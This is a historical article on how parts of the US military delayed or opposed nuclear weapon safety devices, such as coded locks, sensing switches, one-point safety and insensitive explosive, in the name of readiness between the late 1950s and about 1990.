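# Military resistance to nuclear weapon safety devices in the name of readiness

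## Nuclear alert forces and the devices meant to make them safe

Nuclear weapon safety devices are switches, locks and deliberately fragile parts built into a bomb or warhead so that it will not explode by accident or without an order. The United States began to fit them widely in the late 1950s. From then until about 1990, parts of its armed forces delayed, weakened or opposed several of them, often in the name of readiness. Officers feared that the devices would slow a weapon's response or make it fail when the president ordered its use.

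The dispute over safety devices dates from a period of a few years when factories began to deliver weapons fully assembled, with the nuclear material already inside, and the Air Force began to keep loaded bombers within minutes of takeoff. Either change alone would have made accidents more worrying, and together they put complete weapons on runways and in the air every day in peacetime.

### Always and never

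US nuclear weapons must always work if the president authorizes their use, and must never work otherwise. Brewer (2018) sets out this requirement in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons program's engineering laboratory. The political scientist Peter Feaver named it the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan thought that the commands in charge of the weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

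Part of the conflict between safety and readiness is arithmetic. Suppose a weapon can fire only if current passes through a switch, and the switch has a one in a thousand chance of staying open when it should close and the same chance of closing when it should stay open. If two such switches are wired in series and fail independently, unwanted current gets through only once in a million times, but wanted current is blocked about once in 500. If they are wired in parallel, so that either one can complete the circuit, wanted current is blocked only once in a million times, but unwanted current gets through about once in 500.

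The first designers cared mostly that a weapon would always work when used. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001), an engineer who worked on the problem at Sandia for three decades, recalls that Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 because it had material for only a few weapons. Some parts were ordinary, such as clock timers from household ovens, so the designers installed duplicates. By the early 1950s material was more plentiful, and a joint civilian and military committee accepted one failure in a hundred.

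The "never" requirement eventually became much stricter, allowing only a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion each time a weapon was exposed to an accident. The first fully assembled weapons had looser written requirements, between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Comparing even those limits with one dud in a hundred makes them look somewhat stricter than they are, because a weapon goes to war at most once, while thousands of weapons spend decades in storage, on trucks and in aircraft. The calculation about the two switches also depends heavily on the switches failing independently. A fire can ruin both, which is why Brewer emphasizes safety features that fail from different causes.

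### From capsules to sealed pits

For the first decade, a cruder method gave better protection. Most early bombs had their plutonium or uranium in a separate capsule, which crews were to put inside the explosive only in preparation for a strike, in the aircraft's bomb bay. Without the capsule, an accident might set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Stevens calls this control absolute rather than probabilistic, except against somebody deliberately putting the parts together.

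Anyone who wanted to set off a weapon would first have needed a capsule, and civilians held the capsules. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to develop, make and keep the country's atomic weapons. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members of Congress, to oversee the work. The committee's support kept funding for weapons research fairly steady for decades. The military ran and guarded the storage sites, while the commission's custodian, a civil servant of modest grade, lived there as a guest and held the capsules.

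The services disliked civilian custody of the weapons from the start because they thought it harmed readiness. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that for the forces to be ready to use the bombs "it is necessary that they have actual custody of the completed weapons". His side also argued, reasonably, that men who had never handled a weapon could not rely on it in war. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records 14 years between the first bomb test and full military custody of the weapons at the services' own storage sites. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975), written for the Pentagon,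 Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues thought that civilian custody gave way "with surprising speed". Both can be right, since exceptions for weapons overseas were made long before the general rule ended.

Capsule weapons were also slow to prepare. Their batteries needed charging and then lasted less than a month, and assembly took time and trained crews. The services accepted the delay because they expected a long warning before any Soviet attack.

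The sealed-pit weapon, which entered the stockpile in 1957, did away with nearly all of this. The factory sealed the nuclear material inside the explosive, so nobody had to assemble anything before use. New batteries stayed inert until an electrical pulse activated them, then gave power at once. Engineers spoke of a "wooden bomb" that a crew could leave on a shelf like a plank. By Stevens's account, designers liked the new pit chiefly for its more efficient use of scarce nuclear material, rather than for speed. But a sealed-pit weapon always contained everything it needed to explode, and an accident could scatter its plutonium even without a nuclear yield.

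From then on, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", as the Sandia physicist Carl Carlson wrote in a 1959 study. He found this uncomfortable but saw no way round it as long as the country wanted weapons that were ready to use. The study is included in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

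### Bombers on alert

Strategic Air Command (SAC), formed in 1946, flew the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and later also ran its land-based intercontinental missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the heads of the armed services, controlled SAC more closely than other commands because of its nuclear mission.

By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, a growing bomber fleet and missiles in development, and SAC's planners worried that a surprise attack would catch their aircraft on the ground. They decided to keep part of the force always ready to take off. The official history *Alert Operations and the Strategic Air Command* (Strategic Air Command, 1991) dates regular ground alert from 1 October 1957. Crews lived close to aircraft already loaded with bombs and had 15 minutes to get off the ground. General Thomas Power, who had just taken over the command,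 told them that this was the only way to be sure that some of SAC would survive a massive attack. If he was right about the danger, the case for alert was strong, and a bomber could be destroyed on the runway because a safety device had delayed its takeoff by ten minutes.

In 1957 SAC had 11 percent of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers on alert, or about 250 aircraft. The share reached a third in 1960 and, after President Kennedy asked for more, half in July 1961. Some of the bombers were on alert at bases in Britain, Spain and Morocco, closer to their targets. The first Atlas missile went on alert in October 1959.

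Airborne alert went further by keeping bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, where an attack on their bases could not reach them. In a test from March to June 1959, one wing kept five B-52s flying at all times, each on a 24-hour sortie. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 such sorties. In January 1961 Washington let SAC acknowledge the flights, but only if it described them as training.

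A third term, quick reaction alert, refers to armed aircraft or missiles that crews keep ready to launch within minutes. Stevens also uses it for SAC's bombers, but it most often refers to the shorter-range aircraft and missiles that the United States and its NATO allies kept in Europe.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the new weapons for this work, and one of their papers from early 1958 called for part of SAC to be "fully armed and ready for instant implementation of emergency war plans". Stevens reports that for about a year before the sealed-pit weapons arrived, SAC had been putting older bombs on alert, with the capsule already loaded in a mechanism that could move it into place during flight. The electrical systems of those bombs had not had the safety review that the new ones were getting, and the nuclear part did not meet the safety standard expected in peacetime. Nobody told the Atomic Energy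 Commission, which found out because heat from the capsules began to cause reliability problems in the mechanism.

### Safety, control and possession

In the weapons program, detonation safety means protection against a nuclear explosion caused by an accident, a fault or a mistake. Use control means protection against deliberate, unauthorized detonation by a thief, an ally or a member of the weapon's own crew. Custody means legal and physical possession, which doesn't imply the ability to set the weapon off or the right to command the unit that would fire it. In January 1969, for example, the National Guard was running more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States, some of them with nuclear-tipped Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen could not have custody of the warheads because they did not work for the Defense Department. A separate federal detachment at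 each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads.

In its wider sense, "surety" covers the safety, security, control and reliability of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's current order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), leaves out reliability.

Safety and use control are easy to confuse because the hardware is so similar. Stevens points out that both use switches that normally stand open in the weapon's arming circuits. The switches should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, since an accident can happen at any point before then. A use-control switch should close as soon as practicable after a valid order arrives, because from then on it can only hinder the weapon's authorized use.

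A bomber on the runway might carry a bomb with two switches, one controlled by a coded lock and the other a safety device. Both are open before any order arrives. Entering the code closes the first, but the aircraft still has hours to fly with a full load of fuel, and during that time only the safety switch protects against a crash. A single switch for both purposes would close either too early to provide that protection or too late for a commander who wants to know before takeoff that the weapon will work. Sandia therefore kept the two functions separate, both in the hardware and in the teams that designed it.

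### The devices

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Livermore laboratory in California designed the nuclear explosives. Sandia, in Albuquerque with a branch at Livermore, was responsible for the non-nuclear parts, including the arming and firing systems, and so for most of the safety devices. All three laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, then in the mid-1970s for the Energy Research and Development Administration, and then for the Department of Energy. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) traces that department to an act of 1977. The military services supplied the requirements and usually the aircraft equipment that communicated with the bomb.

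The devices fall into a few families:

- An arm/safe switch cuts the firing system off from its power until the crew turns it.
- A consent switch in the cockpit (the "war-peace switch", in the slang of the time) makes a second crew member agree before the aircraft can release a bomb.
- An environmental sensing device closes only under the forces of a real launch or flight.
- Mechanical safing keeps the nuclear part itself from working until the weapon is on its way, and was one early route to one-point safety, the property that setting off the explosive at any single point gives no significant nuclear yield.
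- A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps the weapon inoperable until the right code goes in.
- A strong link is a robust switch that closes only on a unique signal, and a weak link is a necessary part that fails early and for good in an accident.

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety, the later American standard, places strong and weak links around an isolated region inside the weapon. Many warheads lacked at least one of these features, and service resistance is only one possible reason. Sandia's fact sheet *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) attributes designs that fell short of the laboratories' own principles to the tight limits that delivery systems imposed on weight and volume.

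### What readiness measures

Readiness is a force's ability to carry out an authorized order in time. It has three measures, and a safety device can worsen any of them.

The first is reaction time, for which SAC's 15 minutes was the benchmark. A code that has to be sent down the chain of command uses some of that time, unlike a sensing switch, which closes by itself in flight.

Readiness also depends on the share of weapons available, which may fall while a safety device is being installed or after a discovery that one is needed. In 1962 Sandia found that stray radio energy might operate a component in one type of naval bomb, and the bombs went into storage, unavailable for war, until engineers had changed the circuit.

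The last is the probability that each weapon works. If a weapon works 99 times in 100, adding a switch that fails to close one time in a thousand lowers that to about 98.9 times in 100. Whether the reduction matters depends on the switch's real failure rate, and an officer assessing an untried design in 1958 had no record of its failures.

The Pentagon's historians wrote in 1978 that the need for quick reaction was "not by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent detonation or launch. The Defense Department had been more hopeful in the formal rule it worked out with the Atomic Energy Commission and issued in June 1960. The rule required positive measures, meaning design features or procedures, to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield and to prevent arming, launch or release by mistake or without orders. Its stated goal was "maximum safety consistent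 with operational requirements". Stevens reads that wording as a deliberate tilt toward safety, and notes that the earliest known version referred to balancing "required" safety against "desired" readiness. But an officer could just as easily read the final wording as putting operational requirements first and allowing only as much safety as was compatible with them.

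## The argument that safety devices reduce readiness

Officers in the late 1950s had several reasons for putting operational requirements first, and they rarely wrote them all down in one place. Together these reasons form the readiness argument, which holds that the services should refuse, postpone or weaken a safety device because it would reduce readiness. The argument has four premises: the device adds delay or a chance of failure; that delay or failure would matter, either to deterring an attack or to the outcome of a war; the danger the device guards against is already negligible; and trained people and rules guard against that danger well enough without the device.

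The argument compares the readiness lost by adding a device with the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The less likely someone thinks such an explosion is, the smaller the loss of readiness needed to justify rejecting the device, and someone who thinks it practically impossible can reject the device over a tiny loss.

### A "negligible factor"

In March 1958, when the Strategic Air Command was planning to fly sealed-pit weapons, the Joint Chiefs wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk of an inadvertent detonation to a "negligible factor". They reasoned, in papers later published by the National Security Archive, that a weapon would not go off unless "four separate control mechanisms" had operated.

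According to a record in the same file, Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reassured the British prime minister about weapon safety. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, soon objected that their reassurances did not cover sealed-pit weapons. If the explosive in one of these weapons went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium beyond the reach of the blast, and people might have to leave the area. The word "negligible" described only the odds of a nuclear explosion, which Strauss's objection did not address.

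That summer an official briefed Eisenhower on SAC's plans (*Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons*, 1958). He was requesting permission to fly the weapons, not objecting to a safety device, but he argued from much the same premises. He said that bombers in the air would strengthen deterrence, and that the ground alert force had to use real weapons in practice launches or it would be less ready for war during them. Crews would have at least 20 hours of realistic ground training every four months, and any crew that fell below standard would go on probation immediately. He said the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero" because several errors or failures would have to happen on the same flight. He concluded that military need far outweighed the peacetime risk, and asked for about 1,000 flights in the fiscal year.

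The weak point is the assumption that errors happen separately. A combination of separate errors is very improbable, but a single crash can cause several, as the Goldsboro accident showed in 1961. Some of the human safeguards had also failed before then. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists two cases. In 1957 a crewman on a B-36 touched an exposed release cable and dropped a bomb, and in March 1958 another human error dropped one from a B-47 over South Carolina. The conventional explosive went off both times, without a nuclear yield.

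Eisenhower approved an airborne alert exercise in September. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DOD Maneuver of Special Munitions* (1958), the Air Force reported that 108 bombers had taken off between 3 and 31 October, that 106 had completed their missions and that there had been no accidents or incidents. This is weak evidence about rare events, because 108 flights without an accident are statistically compatible with a rate as high as one accident in every 36 flights.

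### General Power's "point of balance"

On 27 February 1959, General Power, the head of SAC, wrote to General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, that an accidental detonation was "extremely remote", partly because of the "Two-Man Policy", under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. But he disliked some of the hardware, particularly the lanyards that pulled the safing pins out of a bomb, and he proposed arrangements that he thought would work better in operations. He wanted "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". Safety engineers also wanted to get rid of the lanyards, which pulled out pins by accident at Goldsboro.

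Power's letter is a moderate statement of the premise that safety devices reduce readiness. An analyst at the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military agency, had gone further in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (October 1957). He expected that safety "carried to the extreme" would reduce reliability and might produce a weapon of no military use, and he doubted that the services would accept any further loss of reliability.

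The Joint Chiefs made the most sweeping claim when Congress's joint committee took up coded locks for weapons in Europe. Eric Schlosser quotes them in his history *Command and Control* (2013): "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them". Power's balance allows for a device that adds a lot of safety and reduces readiness only slightly. The Joint Chiefs' claim barely allows for such a device, and it rules out any device that improves both safety and readiness.

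### Short warning and fragile communications

The case for readiness is much stronger if the enemy strikes first, with missiles. White, the U.S. Air Force chief of staff, told the other chiefs in his March 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* that missile speeds were cutting the time available for a decision, and that future warning radars would probably pick up false targets. He would not launch missiles on a warning from these radars, because nobody could call them back, but he would launch the alert bombers, which would turn back unless they received a further order.

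The bombers might well take off before anyone knew whether the attack was real, and the order to go on would have to reach them in the air. If their weapons also needed a code, the headquarters that held it and the radio links that carried it would be obvious targets in the first minutes of a war. A weapon whose code never arrived would be as useless as one destroyed on the runway. Sandia Corporation favored coded control, but its engineers warned that any assessment had to account for the vulnerability of communications, and that coded control must not give an enemy or a saboteur a way to disable a large part of the arsenal.

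Even if the flaw did not exist, Soviet planners would have a reason to attack first if they believed that destroying a few command posts would leave the bombers with locked weapons. A device meant to prevent an accident could then raise the chance of a war that would be far worse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a war would kill 100 times as many people as an accidental detonation, and that a device removes a 1 percent chance of that accident over its lifetime. The device would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than one in 10,000.

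I think this is a good argument against some locks.

The argument is much weaker against a switch that closes by itself in flight, because the switch needs no message and so has no signal for an enemy to jam. The argument also depends on a change in the risk of war that nobody could measure. Its claim about messages is easier to test. US Strategic Command, which inherited the role of Strategic Air Command (SAC), now estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

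### Accidents as a threat to readiness

Carl Carlson finished his safety study at Sandia in the same month as Power's letter. The study began after Donald Quarles, the civilian deputy secretary of defense, asked the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1957 how to make weapons safer. Carlson got his accident data from the armed services, which were reluctant to share it.

Carlson agreed with Power about a good deal, as his phrase about "playing percentages" suggests, and he put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million. But that figure excluded human error, which the Special Weapons Project's analyst had guessed was about ten times as dangerous as random component failure. If the analyst was right, Carlson's figure left out most of the risk. Carlson wanted hardware that would resist mistakes, sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions".

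He mainly challenged the idea that safety and readiness conflict. He wrote that a nuclear accident could set off public and diplomatic reactions that led to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Others might also mistake the accident for the start of a war. Even an officer who cared only about readiness would therefore have to consider the harm accidents could do.

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst had seen this too. He noted that an explosion could destroy American weapons and aircraft, and that the public would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists, though it blames nobody for an earthquake. Yet he based his acceptable accident rates on an Army study that converted major American disasters over 50 years into equivalent nuclear yields. The reasoning was that the country had survived those disasters and could survive nuclear accidents at a similar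 rate. The study still set a peacetime limit about ten times stricter. He admitted that the conversion ignored the public reaction that Carlson feared.

The Joint Chiefs gave an example of poor safety reducing readiness when they argued for more nuclear tests. The secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, passed on their reasons in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* in 1959. Because of doubts about whether certain weapons were one-point safe, the commission had cut production and the Joint Chiefs had restricted the weapons' movement and deployment. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the restrictions "degrade the state of readiness of both strategic and tactical forces".

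Airborne alert is an example of safety improving readiness. The official who briefed Eisenhower said that SAC had never flown fully assembled weapons before, because the older ones were too hazardous, but that the new ones were safe enough to fly. Sandia's engineers argued more generally in 1961 that more safety "may make a higher degree of readiness tenable". This does not show that any particular switch improves both safety and readiness, but it counts against treating them as opposites.

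### A switch that fails once in 1,000 uses

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a force of 1,000 weapons gets a new safety switch, which fails to close once in 1,000 uses. If the president orders the use of every weapon, the switch will stop one from detonating on average, and adding one weapon to the force would make up for that. There is a 37 percent chance that the switch stops none and a 98 percent chance that it stops no more than three. Planners had already accepted a dud rate of one in a hundred, or ten weapons on average.

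Suppose that without the switch each weapon has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding by accident, and that the switch prevents nine in ten of those explosions. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one accidental explosion in the force is about 3 percent without the switch and 0.3 percent with it. If the yearly risk per weapon is one in 100,000, the chances are 26 percent and 3 percent. If it is one in a hundred million, the chance is only 0.03 percent without the switch, and the case for fitting it is much weaker. At the assumed failure rate, the case for the switch therefore depends heavily on the risk premise and hardly at all on the cost premise.

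The result depends on the switches failing independently. If there is instead one chance in 1,000 that they all share a hidden flaw, the average loss is still one weapon, but the force loses either nothing or everything, and an extra weapon does not help. This worry was plausible, because Sandia chose a single sensing switch for most of the stockpile, a decision Stevens calls cost-effective but decidedly risky, and an early mechanical safing device turned out to have a serious design flaw. The calculation also leaves out any delay the switch might add.

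### The "goofproofers"

Environmental sensing devices should have been fairly easy to accept, because they add no delay and need no code. They grew out of a January 1958 Air Force safety review of the warhead for the first long-range missiles. The reviewers proposed relying mainly on guards to prevent a deliberate detonation. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia supervisor responsible for the warhead's electrical system, objected forcefully and had Stevens add switches that would close only in flight, to protect against mistakes by friendly troops handling the warhead. John Foster, later the director of Livermore, recalled seeing a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with a test meter.

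The Army objected to safety switches that closed during re-entry. Its Picatinny Arsenal designed the equipment that connected the warhead to the Jupiter missile, and Captain Samuel Skemp, the project officer, argued that the switches might interfere with that equipment at the critical moment. This was a reasonable version of the argument that safety devices reduce readiness, since nobody can fix a fault in a warhead that is already falling on its target. Sandia was in too much of a hurry to dispute this, so it changed the switches to respond to the launch instead. The Air Force's safety group endorsed the switches on their merits.

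In 1959 Sandia began a program to put such devices in all the warheads bound for Europe, and people there called them "goofproofers". According to Stevens, whose second-hand account the National Security Archive (2022) repeats, Air Force officers bluntly told Sandia that they had no "goof off" personnel. The name probably offended them because SAC's case for safety rested partly on the quality of its crews, and civilians were suggesting that those crews were careless. The engineers' better argument was that even excellent crews make occasional mistakes, and that handling many weapons over many years gave them many chances to do so. In 1961 the engineers called human behavior "the least understood major factor" in nuclear safety.

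### Money, weight and autonomy

Some objections to safety devices had little to do with readiness. When Sandia redesigned the cockpit control for arming bombs so that crews were less likely to misuse it, the services at first declined to pay for the change. A device that takes up room in a warhead may reduce the warhead's yield or the missile's range without making either slower to respond.

The desire for institutional autonomy is harder to separate from the readiness argument. Picatinny's equipment already sensed the missile's motion to arm the warhead, so Sandia's switch looked like a competitor. Sandia's own weapon project groups had no alert force to protect, but they also resented the order to fit sensing devices, which they saw as interference with their designs.

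One way to tell whether an objection was really about readiness is to see whether it changed when the effect on readiness changed. The Navy long insisted that some of its weapons have a removable part, which the local commander would keep until it was time to fire. It found the same arrangement intolerable for submarine-launched missiles because of the "penalty to readiness". This objection does seem to have been about readiness, since the Navy accepted the safeguard where it had time to use it. The Army's objection to the sensing devices seems different. Sandia met the complaint about interference by making the switches operate at launch instead of re-entry, but the Army still never accepted that they were needed. It may have been protecting its own area of responsibility, or it may have thought the danger too small to bother with.

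## One-point safety: preventing a nuclear yield when the explosive detonates

One-point safety is a property of a weapon's nuclear design, so unlike a coded lock it adds no step between the order and the explosion. A sealed-pit weapon works when its conventional explosive goes off in a coordinated way and squeezes the nuclear material evenly. A crash or a bullet is more likely to set off the explosive at one spot, which squeezes the material unevenly. If the weapon is one-point safe, the conventional explosion still does damage but produces no significant nuclear yield.

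The exact US criterion dates from April 1968, when Carl Walske sent it in a memo to the Atomic Energy Commission. Walske chaired the committee through which the Defense Department dealt with the commission. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) gives the text. If detonation starts at any one point in the explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT (about 1/500,000 of a kiloton) must be no more than one in a million. The nuclear design has to achieve this without a separate safing device.

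The one-in-a-million limit is on the chance of a nuclear yield once the explosive has detonated, not on the chance of an accident. Engineers were using the four-pound figure by 1961 but had not agreed on a probability, and Stevens describes the problems this caused. A 1963 requirement allowed no more than four pounds without stating a probability, and people generally took it to mean a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding that amount. By about 1967, designers knew of a case in which a detonation starting at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. One could still argue that the weapon met the limit by putting the chance of a detonation starting there at, say, one in 1,000 and multiplying the two figures to get one in a million.

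Stevens distrusted this kind of multiplication because it tends to hide the errors in each estimate. If crashes were more likely to set off the explosive at that spot, and the real chance of a detonation starting there was one in ten, the combined risk would be one in 10,000. Walske's wording avoided the problem by requiring every point to meet the limit on its own.

Walske also ruled out relying on mechanical safing, which some earlier warheads had needed. A mechanical device has to move out of the way before the weapon can work. If it moves too early, the weapon is no longer one-point safe, and if it sticks, the weapon is a dud, as engineers found in the 1960s in warheads for the Navy's Polaris missile.

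### Faults that fire a weapon normally

A one-point-safe weapon will still explode at full yield if an electrical fault arms it and sends the firing signal. The one-point criterion does not cover this case, because the explosive detonates as designed. Walske had sent the commission a separate standard for faulty components in March 1968.

Sandia Corporation's engineers explained in 1961 that the protection a weapon needed depended on how it was made one-point safe. If it was one-point safe by design, preventing its electrical system from arming was enough. If it relied on a mechanical device for one-point safety, engineers also had to prevent the device from moving too early. Some mechanical devices prevented a nuclear yield even when the whole explosive fired normally, and in those weapons protecting the device was enough.

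### Safety tests in the 1950s

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history written at Los Alamos, explains why keeping the nuclear material outside the explosive became impractical. In 1955 the laboratory first tested a "boosted" version of the fission device that sets off a hydrogen bomb, in which a small amount of heavy hydrogen greatly increases the yield. Boosted weapons could be smaller and lighter and needed less nuclear material, but they left little or no room for mechanical safeguards, so they had to be safe with the nuclear material already inside the explosive.

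Los Alamos National Laboratory's *75 Years of Weapons Advances* (2019) traces the idea of one-point safety to a mid-1950s visit to an Air Force base by the physicist Harold Agnew, who later became the laboratory's director. The airmen's casual handling of the weapons alarmed Agnew, and he wondered whether one dropped on the tarmac could produce a nuclear yield.

Nobody could reliably calculate whether a design was one-point safe, because the computers were too slow and the physical models too crude. The laboratories instead set off the explosive at one point in a real device and measured the nuclear yield. A safe design gave essentially none, while an unsafe one might give the equivalent of tons of explosive. Los Alamos held 29 tests of boosted designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, and more than a third were safety tests.

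Eisenhower had announced that US testing would stop on 31 October 1958. The laboratories spent almost all of their last test series, in Nevada that September and October, on one-point safety. Some designs passed and others failed, for reasons the designers did not yet understand. The United States went ahead with producing and deploying the designs that seemed safe.

With no more tests to prepare, the designers reviewed the puzzling results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, of the Los Alamos group that designed fission weapons, reported that safety seemed to depend critically on where the detonation began. A design might therefore have passed its test only because the testers had started the detonation at a harmless spot. Osborne and Sayer warned that several systems in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe". Their warning cast doubt on the safety of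 four systems that had become operational in 1958.

### Thirty-five small experiments

Los Alamos could redesign the weapons or add mechanical safing. Mechanical safing was unattractive, and not feasible for some important weapons. A redesign seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium forbade.

The laboratory got around this problem by testing the weapons with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. In a "hydronuclear" experiment, the team detonated the explosive around a small amount of material and looked for the first signs of a chain reaction. They repeated the experiment with slightly more material each time, stopping below an agreed limit. From the trend, they could judge how the complete weapon would behave.

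Los Alamos proposed the experiments in August 1959. Its director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood it. Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead and gave final approval at the end of December, on the basis that no experiment would release more than the equivalent of one pound of explosive. His government held that such experiments were not nuclear weapon tests. The first took place on 12 January 1960, and by 1 April the team had answered the most urgent questions. Los Alamos carried out 35 in all, underground at a remote part of its own site, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest release at Los Alamos was four-tenths of a pound.

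By luck, the designers already had a safer version of the first weapon they studied, and it had gone through a full nuclear test before the moratorium. They knew it would work, so the weapons in the stockpile could have it at once. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without this change, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely when a bomb's explosive detonated at Palomares, Spain, in 1966.

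Results for the other weapon, which was about to enter production, were discouraging. The experiments gave the team enough information to specify a one-point-safe version, but its yield was unknown, and hydronuclear experiments could not determine it. The weapon had to wait until well after the United States resumed testing in September 1961, and finding a design that was both safe and adequate then took a long series of tests. Resuming testing was itself slow. In his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), John Foster recalls that the country had dismantled most of its test facilities and found starting again "technically agonizing".

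### Where the delay came from

The services seem to have caused very little of the delay. Before June 1959 the obstacle was physics, since nobody knew that the four systems had a problem. After that, the main obstacle was the moratorium. Los Alamos also lost some time because many of its testing experts had moved to other work, and Thorn and Westervelt admit that its first response was "faltering".

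Thorn and Westervelt call the military's response "immediate". The Joint Chiefs' 1959 complaint about restrictions on doubtful weapons supports this, since they wanted more tests to remove the doubt and did not ask Eisenhower to accept the weapons as they were. But the Joint Chiefs were arguing for testing, and Thorn and Westervelt were warning of the dangers of a test ban, so both had reason to stress the harm done by the moratorium. Still, the dates support their account of the second weapon, which could not have had a proven safe design before late 1961 whatever the services wanted.

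The role of production schedules is harder to judge. A more cautious program would have held back the new designs until someone could explain the 1958 results. Stevens recalls that Sandia treated delivery dates, set in a plan the president approved each year, as absolute requirements. The services wanted complete weapons for their alert forces, and that demand probably helped put doubtful designs into the field early. But the services were pressing for deployment, and nothing in these accounts shows that any officer opposed the repair once the fault was known.

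The evidence for resistance is therefore much weaker here than for coded locks, where the Joint Chiefs' objections are on record. The stricter wording of 1968 even came from the Pentagon's side. The difference makes sense if the officers' concern was readiness, because a weapon that is safe by design needs no code and can be used as quickly as any other, while an unsafe one may have to stay in storage.

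In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers simulate accidents in three dimensions, which showed that the older two-dimensional models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than previously believed.

### Insensitive high explosive

One-point safety does not stop the conventional explosive from scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares and again at Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Insensitive high explosive makes such scattering much less likely because it is very hard to set off by accident. Its main ingredient, the compound TATB, burns when heated but does not explode, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says that bullets and shrapnel do not make it react. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive. Detonating the insensitive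 kind takes an impact at 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour, according to Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their report to the House committee.

Insensitive explosive also guards against a nuclear yield, because one-point safety matters only if the explosive detonates. Its larger benefit is in reducing plutonium contamination. A detonation turns the metal into particles fine enough to lodge in the lungs and could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometers downwind. A fire produces fewer such particles and contaminates about one square kilometer. Insensitive explosive does not prevent a fire from releasing plutonium, so the panel also wanted bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft to have fire-resistant pits.

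The drawback of the insensitive explosive is that it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a designer needs about half as much again to get the same energy, and a larger warhead to hold it. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" it for all future nuclear weapons, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1979. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless system design and operational requirements demanded the smaller conventional charge. At the beginning of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had it. The extra volume was a problem in nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit inside a gun barrel 155 millimeters or 8 inches wide.

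### The Trident warhead

The Navy had more choice with the W88, the warhead for its Trident II submarine-launched missile. The missile was large enough for either explosive, but in 1983 the Navy rejected the insensitive one because it wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. With insensitive explosive, it would have had to reduce each warhead's yield modestly, lose perhaps 10 percent of the range, or carry seven warheads instead of eight.

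This objection was mainly about performance, meaning what a weapon can do after launch. A missile with seven warheads is ready to launch as quickly as one with eight, and each warhead is as likely to work. An admiral could reasonably call a shorter range a loss of readiness, because it would confine a submarine to a smaller patrol area, where an enemy might find and sink it more easily. But the Navy could have kept the full range by giving up one warhead per missile or some of the yield.

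The loss was also far larger than the one weapon in 1,000 that might be lost to a safety switch. It was one warhead in eight, or 24 of the 192 on a submarine with 24 fully loaded missiles. If the United States needed all those warheads at full range and yield, the Navy had a serious case.

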